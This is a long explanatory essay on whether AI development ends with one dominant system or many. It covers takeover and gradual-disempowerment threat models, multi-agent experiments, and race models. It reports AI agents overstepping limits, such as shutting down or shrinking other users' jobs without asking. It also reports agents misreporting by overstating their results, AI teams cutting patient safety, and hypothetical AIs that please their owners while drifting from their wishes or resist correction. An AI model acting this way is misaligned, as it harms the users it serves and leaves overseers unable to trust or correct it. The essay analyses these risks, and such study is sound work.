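A world of several powers might also be a brief stage before one side wins. A developer with a small lead could earn more, buy more chips and extend its lead. A leader that can beat any one rival may still lose to several together, but the rivals need time to notice the danger and agree on a response. Hadshar and Davidson suggested preventing a large lead from forming. Governments could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used for its strongest one.

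Plan A could make a sudden victory easier if the deal failed. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would be able to start one, and each might want to strike first for fear that another would.

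Destroying the cheat's data centres is supposed to prevent this, but inspectors might have only hours to detect a violation. Even if they detected it in time, the other side might not act. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would discourage them from punishing a cheat, because they would expect to lose their own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and would probably lose its own. Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up, leaving it better placed to win if the deal collapsed.

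Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A and thinks it would reduce the risk of AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination. He leans towards starting with a different version, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. This would leave less hardware for a sudden race, but software is easier to steal, and the smaller models might reason in ways people couldn't read. Governments could add computing power later if they needed it, but they would be reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. If they expanded computing power anyway, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. Human hesitation would then not delay the response, but the AIs would have a power that no rival could check in time.

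## The case that humans can lose out either way

Those who favor one leader and those who favor several rivals both think the number of powerful systems could protect people. Some researchers doubt this, because people could lose control to many AIs as completely as to one.

Carlsmith (2021) argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the main danger is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether one AI system or many bring it about. He supported this with a comparison to chimpanzees, whose fate is largely in human hands even though no single person or institution rules the world. He worried about a world in which nearly all of the most capable AI systems seek power that people never meant them to have, and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. He thought the human position in such a world would be "tenuous", however AI had got there.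 He estimated the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 using six premises, none of which requires a dominant AI. His estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later.

The first condition is more important. Carlsmith accepted that aligned systems could help people detect and resist misaligned ones, and in that case the number of systems would matter. But if nobody has found a way to align very capable systems without making them less competitive, most developers are likely to fail in the same way. He also considered a compromise in which people share power with misaligned systems they can't remove. He doubted it would last, because systems with long-term goals would keep trying to gain more power.

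*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If so, each extra competitor is one more group that might build it, and a long lead helps only if the leader decides not to. Yudkowsky doesn't expect rival AIs to save people either, partly because he thinks they would cooperate closely enough to act as one. These arguments assume that no developer solves alignment. If one did, it would again matter who finished first.

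### The production web

People could also lose to many systems when none of them is trying to conquer anything, though it is less obvious how. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a story in which several technology companies begin by selling ordinary business software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that the programs can do almost their whole job. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so most companies automate management, sometimes including the chief executive.

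The automated companies do business fastest with one another. Those in materials, construction and utilities link up with factories that can build almost anything, until the group needs nothing from outside companies. Critch calls this group the production web. One member develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software, so recursive self-improvement happens across the web without one system becoming far more capable than the rest. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.

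At first people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. This makes it hard to bring an antitrust case against the companies, since such cases depend mainly on showing that consumers are worse off. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they need to track what the companies are doing. Even the boards can't tell whether the machines still serve people or are only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing, increasingly for one another, and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

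Critch told the story two more ways, and people die out in every version. In one retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the other, banks and regulators adapt, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest continue and that person comes back. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one member away. Similarly, shutting down one company in the production web would leave its business for a competitor to take. He therefore wanted to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align individual systems.

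In a fast version of this scenario, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting. A stable balance of power would spare people a war between the AIs, but it wouldn't give people any of that power.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a more general account of how people could lose influence without any sudden takeover. They argued that economies and governments serve people fairly well today both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has relied on human workers.

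About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, households would lose most of their wages and, unless governments redistributed a great deal, most of their spending power. People might still live comfortably while having less and less say over what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would bid up the prices of land, energy and food until people could no longer afford them.

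Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated government to states that live on oil revenue and can pay less attention to their citizens because they hardly tax them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive automation if they are in place early enough. However, Norway still needs its citizens to staff its police and army, and an automated government might not.

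Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AIs could create ideas, spread them and act on them, a harmful ideology might no longer need human followers to survive.

Using one institution to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

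This could happen even if every AI did what its user asked. Competition makes the process hard to stop, because companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. A single world government would avoid only part of the problem. It would remove much of the competitive pressure, but if machines did all its work, it too would have little need of its citizens.

People may start to lose influence well before full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with people assisted by AI. If those with AI assistance are more efficient, they could take over important work even when their results fit human values less well.

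Another paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness, because AI development depends on chips, electricity and huge investment. A breakdown of markets or governments along the way might stop it too, but people would still have to live through the breakdown.

### Would aligned AIs let this happen?

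Other alignment researchers replied to Critch that the AIs in his story must be misaligned with their own users. An aligned AI running a company would automate and trade as much as its competitors, but it would use the proceeds as the shareholders wanted. If drinking water were running out, it would tell the board and work on securing more, so it is hard to see how the shareholders could die of thirst.

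The critics also doubted that looking after people would be much of a handicap. Suppose that one group of owners reinvests 95% of its returns and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99% and earns the same rate of return. The first group falls behind very slowly, and its wealth has grown nearly 7,000-fold by the time the others' has grown 10,000-fold. A few governments also control much of the world's wealth and military power. If honest AI advisers told their leaders that they were all about to die, those leaders would have a strong reason to agree on limits.

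Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an AI chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch thought it dangerous to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct this century because competing cultures gave up control, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

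His critics said that a machine which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. This disagreement is partly about what "misalignment" means. It matters more how much keeping people in control slows companies down, and whether enough companies or governments can agree to accept the delay. If regular checks slowed a company by 1%, a few governments could probably require them everywhere, but if the checks slowed it by half, each government would be tempted to exempt its own companies.

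The critics' reply is stronger against the production web than against gradual disempowerment. An AI aligned with a company's shareholders or a country's leaders protects those people, but a person with no shares, job or political influence might have no powerful AI on their side. That person would have to rely on other people's generosity, even if every AI obeyed its user perfectly.

### Experiments on groups of agents

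Critch's argument depends on agents that serve their own users reasonably well and still produce bad results together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that current AI agents can do this. They created 77 scenarios in which several users wanted more of something than was available. In some runs a single agent served everyone, and in others each user had their own agent, which could usually message the other agents. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models they tested, with messages allowed.

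| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

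In a fourth setting, users shared a food order, a travel booking or a restaurant booking, and one of them made a specific request. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking. The runs in which this happened usually scored higher overall, so what was best for the group could be unfair to individual users. In the shared orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading a message that contained the request.

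Fairly simple changes helped a lot. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients for the same day, finish the booking before ending the call and act on information from relatives. Success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's rate. For the shared orders, they blocked each purchase until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed now succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

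The experiment gives some support to both Critch and his critics. Agents working for different users did badly as a group without anyone intending it, but a common rule often recovered much of the loss. The researchers could impose that rule on every agent at once, but there may be nobody with the authority to do so when agents from different companies meet. The experiment is also only weak evidence in favor of a single dominant AI, because the agent that did so well knew what every user wanted and was trying to serve them all.

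One developer can have similar trouble with its own AI if it runs many copies as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all with the same model and goal. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

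The teams usually gave up more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Claude Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models.

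Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The programmers concentrated on their own parts and were less likely to test the whole program. When they noticed that the program was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but explained the recommender results less well.

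The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single-agent level and nearly closed the recommender gap for every model except Opus 4.6. The consulting teams did best with written requirements and an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. Having agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help.

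These findings are some evidence against the idea that many AIs would keep one another safe just by watching. Reviewers made less difference than one agent with clear authority to act. However, every reviewer ran the same model as the agent it reviewed and worked toward the success of the same project. The experiment therefore did not test Drexler's proposal, which relies on critics with different training and opposing tasks.

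### From today's agents to superhuman ones

More capable models did not consistently work better or worse in teams. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so the results can't support a forecast for much stronger systems. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models.

Some of the failures would probably disappear as agents improved. A superhuman agent should be able to read its messages before placing an order. Agents that could foresee a bad result for the group might agree on rules to prevent it, and some of Critch's critics expect aligned AIs to design better forms of cooperation than people can.

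Greater ability might do less to prevent diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, because an agent that acts on its own initiative can be dangerous too. A much more capable agent with the same training might keep to its task just as strictly and leave the same problems to others.

Neither experiment included an agent trying to seize power from people, and the researchers could always change the instructions and try again. So the results are more relevant to Critch's story and to gradual disempowerment than to the systems that worry Carlsmith, which would resist correction. Even for gradual disempowerment, a clinic is a much easier case than a society, because the researchers could count the patients who missed their deadlines and tell every agent what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that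 there is often no outside standard for judging how well an economy or a culture serves people, so people might not agree that anything had gone wrong, let alone on who should have the authority to fix it.

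## Whether self-improvement leaves one system far ahead

The number of powerful systems will depend partly on how AI progresses once it does most of its own research. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. If progress is steadier, or competitors can quickly copy the leader's advances, several systems will probably stay close together.

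### When progress speeds up

AI can help people build better AI by designing chips, making training more efficient or improving the software that lets a model use tools. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) studies when this help makes progress accelerate. He begins with a model that economists use for research in general. More researchers make faster progress, but they duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they get done. They also tend to find the easy ideas first.

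Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If they make AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The model then gives

growth rate of efficiency = constant × A^(λ − β)

where A is the efficiency of AI, λ is how much additional researchers help, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β. Ord writes the same condition as an exponent, r = 1 + λ − β, that has to be above 1.

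Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Doubling efficiency then raises research effort by a factor of 1.74 and makes further gains 1.41 times as hard, so growth speeds up by about 23%. If β is 1 instead, further gains become twice as hard and growth slows by about 13%. AI still improves in the second case, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The model covers only efficiency, and Ord points out that AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent, which might speed up progress further.

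Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency on a definite date for any value of r above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he thinks even approaching it is less likely than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in rounds, each taking a length of time that Ord calls the generation time. In a toy model from 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This works only if the length of a round can shrink towards zero. An AI might revise its own tools in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quickest kinds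 of improvement to run out if the rest of the system stays the same.

He therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over from human researchers, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off. The gap between competitors would widen most while the leader used AI researchers and the follower still relied on people. If the leader reached a limit that the follower could also reach, the gap would narrow, and even a slow follower could eventually catch up unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop it.

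The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this prediction rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, since good ideas become harder to find and a single slow step can hold up everything else. An AI might become more intelligent by absorbing far more data, for example, but he points out that humanity as a whole already has that knowledge and hasn't become superintelligent. No single person has read everything, though, so the comparison isn't decisive. His broader point is harder to answer, because an AI could get very far ahead through self-improvement only if λ stayed above β through many doublings, and evidence from the first few can't establish that.

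A discussion of Anthropic's research speed, started by METR's Thomas Kwa, shows how one slow step limits the gains from speeding up the others. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI can't speed that work up, even instant coding can only double their output. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists limited computing power and the need for real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, and adds that others may be hard to recognise because they aren't blocking progress yet.

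### What a three-month lead is worth

The same lead in time gives a developer a larger lead in ability when progress is faster. If ability doubles every d months, a developer that is L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its competitor.

| Ability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.19 times | 1.41 times |
| Three months | 1.26 times | 2 times | 4 times |
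| Month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A system with a three-month lead is 19% more capable than its follower if ability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if ability doubles every month. The gap is larger with faster doubling, even though the follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, because the leader improves more in those three months.

If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio between leader and follower rises even though the lead in months stays the same. Ord's equation with r = 2 shows this, again with the follower three months behind on the same curve. A year before the date on which the equation predicts infinite efficiency, the leader is 1.25 times as efficient as the follower. It is twice as efficient three months before that date, and four times as efficient one month before. The real process would depart from the equation at some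 point, but perhaps not before the gap had become large.

A one-off speed-up could also matter a great deal. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times faster but doesn't accelerate it further. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

The meaning of "eight times as capable" depends on how capability is measured, however. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. The same progress looks exponential if we measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If we measure efficiency, an eightfold lead lets the leader run eight times as many AI researchers on the same chips. That is a large advantage in research, but it doesn't mean the leader could defeat its competitor, or that it would try.

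### How followers keep up

If a follower can copy the leader faster than it could redo the work, the leader's real lead is only the time copying takes. Suppose ability doubles every month and a follower steals the leader's weights every six weeks. The leader never gets more than about 2.8 times ahead, even if the follower makes no progress of its own. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who, for this reason, expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

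But stolen weights are a snapshot of one model. The thief still needs chips to run it and the skill to improve it, and the leader may use its newer systems to find spies and fix security flaws. A thief also has to steal more often when progress is faster. A six-week-old copy is 8% behind if ability doubles yearly, but far out of date if it doubles monthly.

Published research spreads easily because competitors can read a paper on the day it appears. Employees who change companies also take knowledge with them, including details that papers often leave out, such as which experiments failed. They may take less as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will understand how the newest system works.

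Limits on chips can either shrink a lead or protect it. If every developer has to wait for the same factories, a leader can't suddenly multiply its computing power, and most of its gains have to come from software, which is easier to copy. But a shortage also makes it harder for developers with less computing power to catch up. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. In Ord's model, with λ at 0.8 and everything else equal, that fivefold advantage would make research 3.6 times as fast. However, the percentages are national totals, and the American chips are split among several competing companies.

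Segal thinks the outlook is worse for countries such as India, Japan and South Korea. He expects they will never catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of power and money and can also speed up their own development.

### When an economic lead becomes permanent

A leader could also pull away by getting richer. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing countries or groups of countries. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps growing through ordinary economic feedback until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance in time. It is a capacity for dominance, whether or not its holder intends to use it.

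The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Its inputs include the size and length of the leader's head start, how quickly each gap shrinks as the follower learns and invests, and how much each gap widens the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use gives developers experience that helps them improve the AI and income that pays for more data centres.

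More use improves an AI, and a better AI attracts more use, which can widen a leader's advantage. Gaps in quality and use also fade by themselves. When hardware is plentiful, the gap grows if the strengths of the first two effects, multiplied together, exceed the two rates of fading, multiplied together. In one of Sytsma's examples, these products are 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), so the leader pulls away even though its AI never improves itself and the follower copies it quickly. In another example, where developers learn little from use, the products are 0.005 and 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

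When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely as it would like, which limits its lead at first. But the leader can use its extra income to build data centres faster than the follower can. If it spends enough, the shortage ends up protecting its lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them, regardless of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the final gap larger. When investment responded quickly, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and in 62% of runs with a two-year one. A leader that far ahead could spend a tenth of its income on AI hardware and in one year spend more than the follower's entire income over nine years.

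These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his inputs, so they are not forecasts. He chose wide ranges because nobody knows the true values. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, better AI directly sped up the leader's further progress. Sytsma drew the number for this effect evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in about five-eighths of all runs. A narrower range based on past technologies would have produced far fewer runaway leads.

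The model is more useful for showing when a follower has to act. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer and counted how often this kept the gap below a hundredfold.

| Follower's response | AI progress feeds on itself | AI progress doesn't feed on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate limits on the leader's research and hardware | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong limits on the leader's research and hardware | 11.5% | 92.8% |
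| Moderate limits on the spread of the leader's AI abroad | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong limits on the spread of the leader's AI abroad | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If AI progress speeds up further AI progress, a follower that waits until the leader is five times richer has usually waited too long. Acting earlier helps, but even strong limits imposed early worked only about a quarter of the time. The results in the right-hand column are more encouraging, but they come from only about 80 runs. They also depend on the follower controlling something the leader needs, such as part of the chip supply chain, and a country that is already far behind may have little such control left.

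Sytsma's simplifications probably exaggerate the gap. He assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, works reliably and stays under control. His main model also assumes that a follower doesn't learn faster as it falls further behind. He acknowledges that if it did, because it had more to copy, the gap could become very large but limited instead of growing endlessly. The model shows how one country could come to dominate the world economy, but a poorer country with nuclear weapons could still refuse its orders.

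### The evidence so far

The most detailed evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

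The size of the effect is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from everyone else, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

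Even a true doubling of speed would only modestly increase the value of a short lead. If ability used to double every year and now doubles every six months, a system three months ahead goes from having 1.19 times its rival's ability to having 1.41 times. Whether the pace keeps rising matters more, but one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell, because a single speed-up that then levels off would look much the same at this stage.

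There is also evidence that AI can't yet do the most creative parts of the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, gave only 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and Claude Fable 5 managed 2%. The agents' reports also overstated their results. A developer that relied on such agents would still need people to check their work, which would limit how fast each round of improvement could go.

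This was a test of one method, and companies have released stronger models since. Agents may also do better when they have a clear number to improve. In a test by the AI company Prime Intellect, for example, agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set standard, starting from 3,290 steps.

METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments without coming up with the main ideas. Whether this help favours the leading company depends on whether it sells its best model or keeps it for its own researchers.

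The gap between the top two developers appears small. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. When Hong tested both models on Epoch's own work, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. However, we can't work out a lead in months from a ranking, and both companies have stronger unreleased models, so one of them could be further ahead than it looks.

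The best Chinese models, which include the strongest models with open weights, are some months behind. If the lag is six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable when ability doubles yearly and four times as capable when it doubles quarterly. Open weights limit how far behind anyone else can fall, because a developer with enough chips can download the best open model and start from there. This limit holds only while companies near the frontier keep publishing their weights.

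The leading AI companies may be starting to pull apart in revenue. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, after a year one would earn about three times as much as the other and could buy more computing power. This resembles Sytsma's reinvestment loop, but between companies instead of countries. Such growth can't continue for long, and Todd notes that competition from open-source models holds prices down, which leaves the leaders less to reinvest.

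### Measurements that would show a lead widening

The most direct measure of a lead is the time between one developer reaching a given level on a fixed set of tests and the next developer reaching it. It should include unreleased models, since a company could build a long lead without releasing anything. We also need to know how quickly ability is doubling, because the same lead in months can mean a larger gap in ability. If the lead stays at three months while the doubling time falls from six months to three, the leader goes from 1.4 times as capable as the next developer to twice as capable.

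The tests have to be hard enough that neither developer gets full marks. Otherwise the follower will seem to catch up once both reach the maximum score, even if it is still behind. Ord raises a related problem with METR's time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task that an AI can complete. The time horizon could in principle become infinite once a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly from experience.

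Ord suggests that governments require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. If generation times fell at one company but not at others, that would be an early warning of a runaway, though not proof, because growth can speed up for a while and then stall.

Sytsma recommends detecting an economic lead by tracking how fast each side expands its use of AI, how much that use improves its models, and how much it invests in hardware. Measuring how long competitors take to copy a new method would also help. If that time stays the same while progress speeds up, copying will close less of the gap.

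Outsiders can't make most of these measurements without the companies' cooperation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could make that judgement because Anthropic had shown it private data. In the separate assessment of acceleration, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Publishing such evidence would make a growing lead easier to see and might help competitors close it.

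## What race models say about the number of competitors

A developer with rivals close behind may be tempted to skip safety work. Economists and AI researchers have studied this temptation with mathematical models in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed. In most of these models, more competitors make the race more dangerous. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the models' assumptions.

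### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and a rival's safe AI is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

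The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If μ is 1, a team with no ability that takes no precautions can tie with the ablest possible team taking every precaution. If μ is 4, an able team can take every precaution and still beat most of its rivals.

If no team knows how able it is or how able the others are, all n teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

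A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, since the AI is safe with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

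With n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n) if μ is less than e × n. When μ and e both equal 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If μ is e × n or more, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, while taking fewer precautions still improves its chances by the same amount.

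### Why information can make things worse

If each team knows its own ability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions because they can do so and still have a good chance of winning the race.

If everyone knows everyone's ability, only the gap between the best two teams matters. If the gap is Δ and the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning this way gives it less than s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, so it has no reason to cut safety that far if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

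The formulas give these chances of disaster, with two teams first and five teams second:

| Enmity and range of ability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own ability | Teams know everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0%, 60% | 33%, 67% | 42%, 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 0%, 0% | 4.7%, 4.0% | 12%, 27% |

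The race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, than when they know something. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks, and two teams that learn they are evenly matched will both cut corners. But once teams know their own ability, knowing their rivals' as well can make the race safer. This happens when e is 0.5 and μ is 1, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can take more care.

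In one cell of the table, five teams are slightly safer than two. When μ is 4, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own ability, a team cuts safety if its ability is below 1.5 in a race of two, or below 3 in a race of five. The winner is below this threshold 14% of the time with two teams and 24% of the time with five. But when the best of five teams is below the threshold, it is usually close to it and cuts safety only a little. The average chance of disaster in those cases is one in six, compared with one in three for two teams.

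This exception gives little reason to want more competitors. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is about 5% or less either way. The advantage also disappears if the teams learn one another's abilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, as would building trust to reduce enmity.

### When the best team can lose

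In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. Its model has two countries and a number, m, that measures how decisive a lead is. A country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

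More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because cutting back on safety is more likely to change who wins. When two countries learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In other races, the risk is lower when both countries know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

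The Manhattan Project shows how not knowing a rival's progress can keep a race going. American officials didn't know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. But disclosure could make Anthropic and OpenAI race harder if it confirmed that they were nearly level.

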